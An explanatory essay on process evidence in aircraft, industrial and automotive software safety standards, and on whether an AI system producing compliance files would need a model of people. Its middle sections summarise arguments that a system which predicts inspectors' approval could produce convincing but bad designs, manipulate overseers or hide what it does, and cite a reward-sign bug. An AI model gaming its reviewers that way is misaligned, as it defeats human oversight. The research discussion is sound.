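# Process evidence in software safety standards, and what producing it requires an AI system to know about people

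## What the three standards ask for besides working software

Process evidence consists of the records that show how people planned, wrote, checked and changed a piece of software. Product evidence consists of the requirements, code, tests, analyses and proofs that bear directly on what the software does. The international standards DO-178C (aircraft), IEC 61508 (industrial systems) and ISO 26262 (road vehicles) require both. A developer who wants approval for an autopilot, an emergency shutdown system or a brake controller must therefore deliver a compliance file along with the working software. This file contains all the documents and records an assessor uses to decide whether the work meets the standard. The assessor may be a certification authority, someone to whom the authority has delegated the task, or a functional safety assessor.

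Committees wrote these standards for human teams, and the records list authors, reviewers and approvers. Some AI safety researchers would like powerful engineering systems that have no model of humans, meaning no information the systems could use to predict what people believe, prefer or approve. Whether such a system could produce a compliance file depends on what process evidence contains and why the standards require it.

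### Scope and criticality levels

RTCA, an American standards body, wrote DO-178C with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12C. Companies apply it to software in aircraft, engines, propellers and separately approved equipment. The standard has no legal force of its own, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognise it as one acceptable way to meet the airworthiness rules. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), an applicant may use another method if it gives equivalent software safety and EASA approves it. An applicant who chooses DO-178C must satisfy every objective for the software's level. An objective is a result the developer has to show, for instance that the source code complies with the requirements it is meant to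 implement. DO-178C also describes activities for meeting each objective, but the developer may substitute others.

The level is a grade of criticality. A separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft system sets it, according to the worst effect that misbehaving software could have. Level E software has no safety effect and no objectives. The annex tables of DO-178C give these totals for the other levels:

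| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Tests that show the separate effect of each condition in a decision; verification of object code that has no counterpart in the source code; more checks by independent people |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Compatibility with the target computer; verifiability of design and code; tests that exercise every decision outcome; more checks by independent people |
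| C | Major | 62 | Detailed (low-level) requirements; checks of architecture and source code; tests that execute every statement; five more planning objectives |
| D | Minor | 26 | |

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, such as a shutdown system that closes a valve when pressure rises too far. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) intends it both as a basis for industry-specific standards and for direct use by developers whose industry has none. Its grades are safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 corresponds to between one dangerous failure per billion hours and one per hundred million hours, and each step down allows a rate ten times higher. These targets suit hardware, which wears out at random, but software fails because somebody built a fault into it. For software, developers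 therefore use the SIL mainly to choose techniques for specification, design and testing. Tables in Part 3 list these techniques and show how strongly the standard recommends each one at each SIL.

Carmakers and their suppliers apply ISO 26262, which adapts this scheme to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D. Engineers rate each hazardous event for the severity of the possible injury (S1 to S3), the exposure to the driving situation (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), which is the chance that a driver or bystander could still avert the harm. The worst combination, S3 with E4 and C3, gives ASIL D. Lowering any factor by one class lowers the result by one level, until only ordinary quality management applies. Controllability is a judgement about people, but engineers normally make it before software development begins, and the software team receives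 the resulting ASIL.

### Editions in force in 2026

The first DO-178 appeared in 1982. Revision B, a complete rewrite, followed in December 1992 and introduced levels A to E. The committee that produced revision C worked from 2005 to 2011 under instructions to stay compatible with B, so the current text is largely a clarified version of the 1992 guidance. The committee also wrote supplements on model-based development, object-oriented technology and formal methods, and a separate document on qualifying software tools.

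The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, is still current. A third edition is at its final vote, which closes on 13 November 2026 according to the catalogue record for Part 1. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from an industry group that helps revise the standard, puts publication in early 2027. The revision extends the process side of the standard. According to IEC's summary, the new Part 1 contains more detailed requirements on competence and new requirements on the independence of those who carry out safety assurance. In Part 3, which covers software, IEC has moved traceability from the individual development phases to a table of management activities that run through the whole life cycle.

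ISO published the second edition of ISO 26262 in December 2018, and it is also still current. Work on a new Part 6, the software part, began on 21 October 2024, according to the project entry *Road vehicles* from the German standards institute DIN. The safety certification company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the third edition would not come out before 2027.

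### Product evidence and process evidence

DO-178C describes 22 kinds of "life cycle data", its term for what a project writes down. Five are plans: one that explains to the authority how the project will satisfy the standard, and one each for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. Three are sets of rules the project must follow when writing its requirements, design and code. Development produces the requirements, the design description, the source code, the executable object code and any parameter files the code reads. Verification produces test cases, procedures and results. Trace data links these items to one another. The rest are administrative: indexes of the configuration and of the development environment, problem reports, configuration management records, quality assurance records, and a closing summary of what the project achieved and where it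 departed from its plans. The applicant submits a few of these to the authority and, under EASA's guidance, must make the others available on request.

Product evidence includes a requirement that sets how fast a control surface may move, the result of a test on the target computer, and a measurement of which statements the tests executed. Process evidence includes a quality assurance record that the team met the agreed conditions before it moved from design to coding, and a change record that shows why an engineer altered a requirement, which other items the change affected and who authorised it. Many documents hold both. In a review record, the finding that a requirement is ambiguous is about the product, while the reviewer's name, the date and the version under review are about the process.

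Process evidence is a large part of the file even for the least critical software. Of the 26 objectives at Level D, two concern planning, six configuration management, two quality assurance and three liaison with the certification authority, which makes thirteen in all. The number of configuration management and liaison objectives stays the same up to Level A, and most of the objectives added at higher levels call for closer examination of requirements, design, code and tests. A developer therefore cannot avoid process evidence by limiting a design system (an AI system meant to know its technical domain and little else) to low-criticality work.

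### The limits of testing

For the most critical functions, no feasible amount of running the software could replace this record-keeping. Aviation guidance for large transport aircraft limits catastrophic failure conditions to about one in a billion flight hours. Two 1993 papers explain why testing cannot confirm such a rate: Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

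Suppose that failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours of testing is then e^(−λt). To claim with 99 per cent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system at exactly that rate would survive it only one time in a hundred:

e^(−λt) = 0.01, so t = 4.6 / λ = 4.6 × 10⁹ hours.

That is about 525,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would take about 525 years, and they would have to run without failure on inputs that accurately reproduce real flight.

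Littlewood and Strigini also make the point in Bayesian terms. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate (a flat prior) and then watches the system run for t hours without failure, the probability that it will survive a further s hours is t / (t + s). The system therefore has a one-half chance of running for the same length of time again without failure, and a lower chance of running for longer. A thousand copies that run without failure for a year accumulate about 8.8 million hours. By this formula, the chance of a further billion hours without failure is below one per cent.

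The obvious ways around this problem do not help much. Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and use a majority vote among their outputs, but Butler and Finelli argued that the gain depends on the versions failing independently, which testing cannot establish at these rates either. Littlewood and Strigini found that the record of earlier products from the same process could support only much more modest claims.

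Process evidence came in to fill part of the gap left by testing, though only indirectly. If competent people followed a disciplined method and others checked their work, fewer faults should remain where tests did not reach. Nobody can turn that reasoning into a failure rate, and DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level does not assign one. The limits of testing therefore explain why the standards require more than tests, but they do not show that these particular records are the right supplement.

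### Explicate '78 and the argument inside DO-178C

DO-178C lists objectives without a connected explanation of why meeting them makes software safe enough to fly. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to recover that explanation. Working at NASA's Langley Research Center for the FAA, they rewrote the standard as an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a conclusion. Each step has a conclusion, the premises for it and a warrant, which is the reason those premises are enough.

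The reconstruction of DO-178C's argument followed three rules to avoid improving the standard. It used the standard's own wording wherever possible, kept speculation about motives to a minimum, and set out the whole argument before evaluating it. Because DO-178C permits alternative activities, the reconstruction left out nearly all activities and built the argument on objectives. It began with Level D and then moved on to the more stringent levels.

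The Level D case has two parts. Its main argument concludes that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This argument has two premises, both about correctness. The high-level requirements must be a satisfactory refinement of what the aircraft system requires of the software, and the executable code must satisfy those high-level requirements. Correctness establishes safety only because a separate safety process has already put everything that safety needs into the system requirements and also receives any new requirement that the software developers introduce.

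A separate confidence argument concludes that the evidence is good enough to justify believing the main argument. At Level D it has five branches, covering planning, verification of the verification results, configuration management, quality assurance and certification liaison. Configuration management, for example, gives every version an unambiguous label, without which nobody could tell which item a piece of evidence referred to. It also records the development environment, which people need to know to rebuild the code exactly, because two versions of a compiler may turn the same source into slightly different programs.

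As criticality rises, the standard relies more on the confidence argument. Level C adds low-level requirements, which Holloway and Graydon first placed in the main argument and later moved to the confidence argument. Several DO-178C experts agreed with the move. Level B repeats ten findings but requires independence, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking, and it requires the same for measures of test coverage. At Level A, the main argument consists only of the Level B conclusion, so the two levels differ only in confidence. Software whose failure could destroy an aircraft must have the same properties as software one level below it, but the developer must give stronger grounds for believing that it has them.

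Level A adds more than paperwork. The confidence side of the case contains low-level requirements and test coverage, which are product evidence under the usual definition. The two objectives that Level A adds are technical: a stricter measure of coverage, and a check on object code that cannot be traced to the source. Level A also requires more independence, which is shown by process evidence in the narrower sense, records of who checked what and under whose control.

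More troublingly, Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no stated warrant, meaning no reason why a set of premises should suffice for its conclusion. To show at Level D that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements, a developer must show compliance, accuracy and consistency, and traceability. Level C requires three more findings for the same conclusion. Neither DO-178C nor its companion DO-248C, a collection of 84 frequently asked questions and 21 discussion papers, explains why three findings are enough at Level D but six are necessary at Level C. Holloway and Graydon could write only that showing these things is sufficient for the level. Stated reasons do exist for a few objectives, including statement coverage and testing on the target computer.

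The gap goes back to the drafting committee, whose members tried to write a comprehensive rationale. They broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little about why and even less about which objectives belonged to which level. Holloway and Graydon suspect this helps explain why applicants report different treatment from different assessors. They also suggest a second cause. Every branch of the case ends in a document, and under DO-178C, these documents should be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable. But no objective requires developers to show directly that the requirements are complete or modifiable, so some assessors may ask them to and others may not.

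The standard specifies which results a compliance file must show. It often gives no reason from which the writer, human or machine, could work out how much support is enough, and the assessor makes that decision.

Holloway and Graydon do not claim that theirs is the only or best case one could draw from DO-178C. The FAA's former chief scientist for software criticised early versions in detail, and when Holloway and Graydon presented the work at public meetings in 2014 and 2015, nobody raised strong doubts about its fidelity. This is decent support for the reconstruction as a reading of the standard, but it does not test whether the standard works. Holloway and Graydon also held that the supporting arguments can hardly be judged adequate or inadequate without the details of an actual project.

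### Criticism and proposed alternatives

Critics have long objected that a well-documented process can produce bad software. John McDermid, a software safety specialist at the University of York, argued in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001) that there was little evidence linking the prescribed processes to the integrity they were supposed to deliver. A committee of the US National Research Council similarly argued in *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* (2007) that developers should state explicitly what they claim about a system and support the claim with direct evidence. Holloway and Graydon give the example of a developer who follows DO-178C faithfully but may still implement bad requirements, however well, because the system requirements omit a known hazard.

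In *Criteria for accepting alternative standards to ED-12C/DO-178C and ED-80/DO-254* (2023), EASA and the FAA argue from experience that the existing standards have met the safety needs of current systems. This is a serious point in the standards' favour, but it cannot show how much the process records contributed, since the same aircraft also had experienced engineers, heavy testing and redundant systems.

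The objection is strong against the inference that good planning and diligent quality assurance produce good code, but much weaker against records that establish what a piece of product evidence refers to. Without those records, even a flawless test report is worthless, because nobody can show that it refers to the build now in the aircraft.

That difference shows up in the proposed replacements. The FAA has sponsored work on the Overarching Properties, three properties that could replace the long list of objectives, and the Explicate '78 case contributed to the first draft. Intent means that the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures the desired behaviour. Correctness means that the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable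 effect. All three describe the product, and none prescribes a plan or a review meeting. The applicant would argue for each in an assurance case and would still have to cite requirements, analyses and test reports. Somebody would have to show which versions these concern and what has changed since. Showing Intent would also require knowing what the customer, the operator and the authority want, which does not appear in the code.

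The second proposal keeps far more of the process. In 2019 EASA and the FAA set up a task force with industry to find a way to judge standards from outside aviation. The task force produced the "abstraction layer", twenty criteria distilled from DO-178C, its counterpart for electronic hardware and the related regulatory guidance. Each criterion has a rationale and items to check, graded from A to D. Evaluators compare a whole standard or published method with the criteria, identify gaps and propose ways to make up for them. EASA and FAA's *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024) assigns this evaluation to standards bodies, industry associations and recognised working groups. The authorities do not plan to use the criteria on individual aircraft projects because they fear inconsistent results.

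The task force sorted the items by a distinction close to the one in Explicate '78. Means that are "directly-impacting" give direct evidence that an item behaves as intended and safely, while those that are "confidence-adding" give reasons to think that evidence is sound. Correctly transforming system requirements into software requirements is directly-impacting, recording the links between them is confidence-adding, and planning is both.

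The criteria are more abstract than DO-178C's objectives, but they still require records. Seven of the twenty deal with planning or processes that run alongside development: plan definition, plan agreement, feedback, configuration management, change management, problem reporting and process assurance. EASA and FAA want plans detailed enough that every team member would apply them the same way. Change records must include the purpose of the change. At Levels A and B, the checks on most work must be independent of the work itself. The criterion on plan agreement involves the organization most. It requires the process to identify the relevant stakeholders, communicate the plans to them and have those who must follow the plans evaluate and accept them.

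Nobody has yet shown publicly how well the criteria work. The task force tried them on ISO 26262 and revised them based on the experience, but EASA did not publish the trial report, which was written only to validate the criteria. The criteria exclude artificial intelligence and machine learning, for which the two agencies expect to need new methods of "learning assurance". They also leave out certification liaison, because other industries have no equivalent. That duty still applies alongside the criteria, so an applicant using another industry's standard would still have to deal with the authority.

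## What counts as a model of people, and why some researchers want to avoid one

A compliance file succeeds only if human assessors accept it, so a design system that could predict what they will accept would have an advantage in writing one. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that this kind of ability is a hazard in very capable AI, and they called for more research on systems that work without it. Scott Garrabrant works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety.

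They used "human model" for any model that an AI system learns from the ways people express their values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, and for models that imitate other parts of human thinking. A human model in this sense captures the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting what they would want on reflection, rather than those wants themselves. An example is a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. All such models let a system predict people's judgements or behaviour.

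### The transit system and the independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant imagined a city that wants its mass transit system designed by an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The developers run the AGI in an isolated test environment, first on invented city data and then on more unusual data. Its designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other evidence. The developers must decide whether to run it on the real city and build the system it designs.

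Whether inspectors can trust a design that looks good to them depends partly on whether the system that produced it models people. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about the inspectors, a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. A system that also knows what inspectors approve of can also get approval by producing a design that is merely convincing. If convincing bad designs are easier to find than good ones, the inspectors should expect such a system to fool them.

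A calculation with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that half of all designs are good and that every good design passes inspection. If one bad design in ten also passes, the probability that a passing design is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. If the system knows the inspectors well enough that eight bad designs in ten pass, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 per cent. The inspectors do the same work in both cases, but their approval is much weaker evidence in the second. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to an exam, which shows what students know if they have studied the material but mainly shows their ability to pass tests if they have studied only past papers.

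The example carries over easily to software certification, with the assessor in place of the inspectors and the compliance file as the source of the arguments and metrics. This comparison rests on reasoning alone, and nobody has measured how large the effect would be in certification.

Leaving out human models does not remove the problem completely. Developers who notice a flaw in a design will reject it, debug the system and try again. After enough rounds, they may end up with a design whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant called this "outer-loop" optimization because the selection happens outside the system. They worried more about "in-loop" optimization, in which the system itself searches for outputs that people will approve. That search puts stronger pressure on the result and happens more often, since a team may debug a system a few dozen times while the system may compare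 thousands of candidates in a single run.

Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about manipulation extends the same reasoning beyond the designs people plan to inspect. They regarded a system that models people accurately as close, in the space of possible designs, to one that uses the model to manipulate them. A system with a good psychological model of people could more easily break into protected computers, hide what it is doing or manipulate the people in charge of it, because it could predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook.

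They also worried that if an ordinary bug reversed a system's objective, the result might be worse when the objective referred to human preferences than when it referred to, say, solving puzzles. OpenAI had such a bug while training a language model on human ratings. A coding change reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which the company had told raters to score very low.

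Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their case against human models decisive. People find it hard to specify a useful task completely, and a system that knows what they want can fill the gaps. Systems with human models may also perform better on many tasks. Even apparently neutral tasks reveal information about people. A transit system is designed for passengers, and a puzzle contains traces of whoever set it. Software requirements also reveal such information. For example, a system could infer something about pilots' attention from a rule about how long a cockpit warning must sound.

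### Shah's objections and the later debate

Rohin Shah, who later worked at DeepMind, accepted much of this reasoning but doubted that it led to a workable programme, mainly because a system deliberately kept short of information about what people want would be limited in its usefulness. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of this information halves the number that remain, so twenty bits narrow the choice to about one in a million. Shah expected the most useful systems to be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits, which means that they understand people well. A design system is roughly a tool with a formal specification, and Shah allowed that such tools might be useful without modelling people, though he expected their usefulness to be limited too.

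He also questioned the audit's independence. An audit checks whether a design agrees with people's preferences, so a system that passes must already contain some information about those preferences. This is correct, so independence can only be a matter of degree. The degree still matters, because knowing that passengers want short journeys is very different from knowing which charts reassure an inspector.

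Other critics thought that nearly every practical concept contains human assumptions, and that pressure to reduce human modelling might make whatever modelling remained harder to detect. Defenders of the idea answered that they aimed to avoid particular hazards such as manipulation, and had never sought complete independence from anything human.

Human oversight involves a harder trade-off. When people watch how a system reasons and correct it, the system can learn about them from the corrections. A developer who wants no human model may therefore have to give up some supervision that would have made the system safer. In a public conversation with Garrabrant in 2021, Shah argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, so a physics system would need to learn little and a sales system a lot, whatever the source of the training feedback. Garrabrant replied that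 feedback on the process brings in more information about people than feedback on results alone, which Shah said he had not appreciated before. Using figures he admitted making up, Shah guessed that process feedback might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold but add only about one per cent in a sales system.

Process feedback in this sense means people's judgements used to train a system, which is different from process evidence. An AI system can write process records without learning from anyone's opinion of them. But if a developer trains the system on assessors' verdicts about those records, the verdicts become process feedback.

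By 2021 Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He thought overseers might one day be able to tell whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or about people, but he was much less hopeful that they could tell harmless thinking about people from manipulative thinking. Overseers would therefore have a better chance of enforcing a ban on all thinking about people than a ban on only the manipulative kind.

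Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He agreed that a science system ignorant of people would probably carry less risk while it was only somewhat more capable than humans. He feared it would carry more risk once it was far more capable, because a system with its own goals might seek resources and quickly learn about the people who control them. Garrabrant acknowledged another risk, that a system that learned to reason without human guidance might reason in ways nobody understands. Both thought the approach unlikely to work as a complete plan for safe AI. Garrabrant wanted it investigated anyway because its risks differ from those of the alternatives, while Shah would have put the effort into oversight. But Shah also favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, so the two were closer on engineering software than on the approach in general.

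A more recent proposal, "Scientist AI" by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), shares part of the aim. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) places it among proposals for passive oracles, systems that answer questions about the world but do not act in it. Such a system has no goals to pursue, but it may know a great deal about people, since they are part of the world it describes. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to restrict that knowledge itself. Other safety proposals listed in the paper instead require accurate predictive models, in some cases of how humans will respond.

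### Four grades of knowledge about people

Any record that names a person contains some information about people, so a yes-or-no answer to whether a system has a human model is too coarse for a compliance file. It helps to distinguish four grades of human model.

| Grade | Knowledge about people | Example in a compliance file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copying a supplied name or role | A review tool supplies the reviewer's name, and the system enters it in the review record |
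| 2 | Applying a rule to such labels | The system compares the author and reviewer of a Level A requirement and flags the record if they are the same |
| 3 | Holding facts about people and their organization | The system states that the reviewer has the required training and reports to a different manager from the author |
| 4 | Predicting people's judgement | The system chooses one explanation of a failed test over another because it expects the assessor to accept it |

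At grades 1 and 2, names are only labels. If someone replaced every name with an arbitrary number, the system could do the same work without any information that the numbers stood for people. Grade 3 requires facts about what the labels stand for, such as who holds which post, or that the chief engineer must approve every change. These facts are not predictions, but the difference can be small. A list of the changes the chief engineer approved and rejected over ten years is also a set of facts, but a system could learn from it to predict the next decision, which is grade 4.

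The argument about independent audits concerns grade 4, because approval loses value as evidence when the system can predict it. The manipulation argument also mainly concerns grade 4, though grade 3 facts would help a manipulator who needed to know whom to approach. Garrabrant's later argument about boundaries gives a reason to be careful with grade 3 too, since an overseer may find it hard to tell where facts about an organization turn into reasoning about the people in it. These arguments give little reason to worry about a program that copies a reviewer's name into a field.

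The grades describe the knowledge a task requires, and a particular system may have far more. A language model trained on large amounts of human writing has plenty of knowledge at grades 3 and 4, even when its task is only to copy a name. If a record needs only grade 1, a system without a model of people could produce it, but the system a company actually uses may still have one.

### What could force a system to have a model

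Some theorems seem to show that any competent system must model its surroundings. If they applied to compliance work, sorting records into grades would be pointless, because any system that could satisfy an assessor would have to model the assessor anyway.

Whether a task forces a system to have a model depends on what "having a model" means, and usage varies widely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together, all of which researchers call world models. The claim that a task forces a system to have a model might mean that an outside observer can describe the system's behaviour as mirroring something in the world, or that someone could recover accurate predictions about the world from that behaviour. A weaker claim is that a model is the easiest solution for training to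 find, although others exist. Shah's point about usefulness is mostly of this weaker kind, while the theorems concern mirroring and recoverable predictions.

#### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, considered a regulator that responds to a system in order to keep outcomes steady. Call the system's state *s*, the regulator's response *r* and the outcome they jointly produce *z*. A good regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible, which means that it minimizes their entropy:

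H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Suppose that in the same state *s* the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂, and that z₁ is at least as common overall. If it always chose the response leading to z₁, outcomes would be more concentrated and their entropy lower. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome from a given state. Several responses may produce that outcome, but the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them. Its response is then a function of the state, r = h(s), which Conant and Ashby counted as a model of the system. They concluded that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

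The assumptions are demanding, since the original version requires perfect knowledge of the system's state and deterministic mappings, according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026). The conclusion is also weaker than the title suggests. Richens and colleagues point out that *h* may be a constant function, giving the same response in every state. For example, a valve that is always shut keeps the flow at zero whatever the pressure upstream. It regulates the flow perfectly and so counts as a "model" of the pressure without containing any information about it.

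Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that the 1970 proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Their version covers every good regulator, including one that senses only part of its surroundings. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives sensory input. But the model can be trivial, and the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, so someone who inspects the machine may not find them.

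One can force record-keeping into this framework. Let *s* be the name that a review tool supplies, *r* the name the system writes, and *z* whether the two match. The system keeps *z* constant by copying the supplied name, so *r* = *s*. By Conant and Ashby's definition, it then has a model of the supplied names, which is grade 1 knowledge. The theorem gives no reason to expect the system to know anything about the people named.

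#### General agents and world models

The 2025 result concerns real predictions and is much stronger. Richens and colleagues studied agents that choose actions to achieve a given goal. In their setting, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state completely and has at least two actions available. The probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes. The agent's policy is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

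A goal may consist of a sequence of subgoals, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the sequence. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, it must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can query such an agent can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

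|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best agent, the error is at most 0.1 on goals of depth 101 and at most 0.01 on goals of depth 10,001. An agent that can handle long enough sequences of subgoals must therefore contain accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.3, and the agent will attempt it ten times. The agent can aim for at most *r* successes or for more than *r*. When *r* is 2, "more than 2" is the better bet and wins about 62 per cent of the time, but when *r* is 3, "at most 3" is better and wins about 65 per cent of the time. A good agent therefore switches bets when *r* goes from 2 to 3, and an observer can infer from this switch that the probability is near 0.3, without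 looking inside the agent.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. These results are encouraging, though 20 states is a very small test.

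*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original result's restrictions. It covers agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and environments that the agent sees only in part. It also covers agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals. A developer therefore cannot avoid the conclusion just by adding randomness or hiding part of the environment.

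Whether the agent must model people depends on whether its goals involve them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. To choose well, it has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding an engineer, which is a small prediction about a person. An agent whose environment consists of source code, a compiler and a set of tests needs to predict what those will do. If the environment also included an assessor, and many long goals depended on the assessor's decisions, the agent would have to contain information about how the assessor is likely to decide. The theorem would then apply to grade 4 knowledge, but only loosely, because it assumes fixed probabilities and real assessors learn and change their minds.

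#### Records whose contents someone supplies

Filling in a supplied record is a different kind of task. The system receives the engineer's name, the date and the version number as inputs and has to put each in the right place. It does not steer anyone towards a decision, and its success does not depend on how a reader will react. Copying a name into a field is a very immediate goal. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal while its behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, so such an agent does not need a world model.

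Producing a whole compliance file is a longer job. The system may have to plan the order of analyses, repeat tests after a change and keep hundreds of documents consistent. By the reasoning of the 2025 theorem, a system that did this reliably across a wide range of goals would need a good model of the files and tools. It would need a model of the engineers only if it also had to get decisions from them or supply information they had left out. For example, the system can copy an engineer's stated reason for changing a requirement, but if the field is blank and it has to work out what the engineer was thinking, it needs to know something about the engineer.

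## Traceability and configuration management records

Much of the process evidence in a compliance file consists of links between items and their version histories, and these records can be extensive. *Safety Evidence Traceability*, by Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, examines a railway project with a hazard log of more than 500 entries and 2,500 links from safety requirements to other items. It estimates that a typical project of this type has around 10,000 requirements. Most of this material is about the software, and people appear mainly as authors and approvers. A design system can record who they are without predicting anyone's judgement, but it cannot supply the approval itself.

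### From system requirement to test result

Under DO-178C, the chain begins with the system requirements that aircraft designers assign to software. Developers refine these into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the source code without further information. Another branch leads from the requirements to the tests. A test case gives inputs and expected results, a test procedure gives the steps for running it, and a test result records what happened. Developers record the links between neighbouring items on both branches. The chain is shorter at Level D, which needs no low-level requirements.

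Traceability links have to work in both directions, so that someone can follow them down from a system requirement to see whether the project has implemented and tested it, or up from a piece of code to see why it is in the software. Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends traceability in both directions at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. Clause 6 of ISO 26262 Part 8 requires links from each safety requirement to its source, to the lower-level requirements or design that realise it, and to its verification.

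### Checking the links

The items and links form a graph. Each node is an item with an identifier, a kind (such as "test case") and a version number, and each edge is a recorded link between particular versions of two items. A program can search the graph for gaps in five steps:

1. For each requirement, look for something on the level below that implements it.
2. For each software requirement, look for a test case, a procedure that runs the case, and a result.
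3. For each piece of source code, look for a requirement. DO-178C's term for code without one is "extraneous code", and the developer normally has to remove it or write the missing requirement.
4. For each software requirement, look for a parent on the level above. If there is none, either someone forgot the link or the developers introduced the requirement themselves. DO-178C classes the latter as a derived requirement, which needs a stated reason and must go to the system safety process.
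5. For each link, compare the versions it names with the current versions. If either item has changed since, mark the link for another check.

Each step looks at every item or link about once, so even 10,000 requirements take a computer very little time.

A fire alarm shows what the checks can find. de la Vara, Nair and colleagues, in *Towards a Model-Based Evolutionary Chain of Evidence for Compliance with Safety Standards*, reproduce an example of IEC 61508 evidence in which a platform's protection system must detect a fire within two seconds. The software must show an alarm less than one second after the sensor detects the fire, and the sensor driver must read the sensor at intervals of less than 200 milliseconds. Suppose a programmer also wants to avoid false alarms and makes the driver report a fire only after two high readings in a row. Leaving out the part that displays the alarm,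 the trace data might look like this:

| Item | Content | Linked upward to | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYS | Detect a fire within 2 seconds | Top of the chain | |
| HIGH | Show an alarm less than 1 second after detection | SYS | Passed |
| LOW-1 | Read the sensor at intervals under 200 ms | HIGH | Passed |
| LOW-2 | Report a fire only after two high readings in a row | No link | Passed |
| CODE-1 | Reading routine | LOW-1 | |
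| CODE-2 | Filter routine | LOW-2 | |

Every software requirement has code and a passing test, so steps 1 to 3 find nothing wrong. Step 4 reports that LOW-2 has no parent. Nothing in HIGH mentions filtering, so LOW-2 is a derived requirement, and the safety engineers need to see it. Waiting for a second reading delays the alarm by up to 200 milliseconds. An intermittent sensor fault could also prevent two high readings from ever coming in a row, and the alarm would then stay silent. The tests could not reveal this because the test for LOW-2 checks only that the filter works as specified.

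None of the five steps uses a name or a role, so the program would report the same gaps if someone deleted every author and reviewer from the data. The checks therefore do not need even grade 1 knowledge. Deciding whether LOW-2 is derived or is missing a link requires understanding sensors and alarms, which a design system should do.

The program can check that a link exists but not whether it is correct. A test case may be linked to one requirement but test another, whether an engineer, a matching tool or a language model proposed the link. Nair and colleagues list confidence in the recorded links among the main difficulties for suppliers and certifiers. Checking a link requires reading the test and the requirement together, which is again mostly an engineering task.

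Researchers have already automated checks of this kind. *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification* (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, 2014) covers 218 studies, several of which used OCL, a language for writing rules about models, to confirm that links were consistent and that the evidence a standard requires was available. Of the 105 studies that proposed a way of assessing evidence, only 6 per cent used such logical methods, while 68 per cent used qualitative methods, chiefly structured argument. Rules can check that evidence is present and linked, but researchers mostly use argument to judge whether it is good enough.

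### Versions, baselines and control categories

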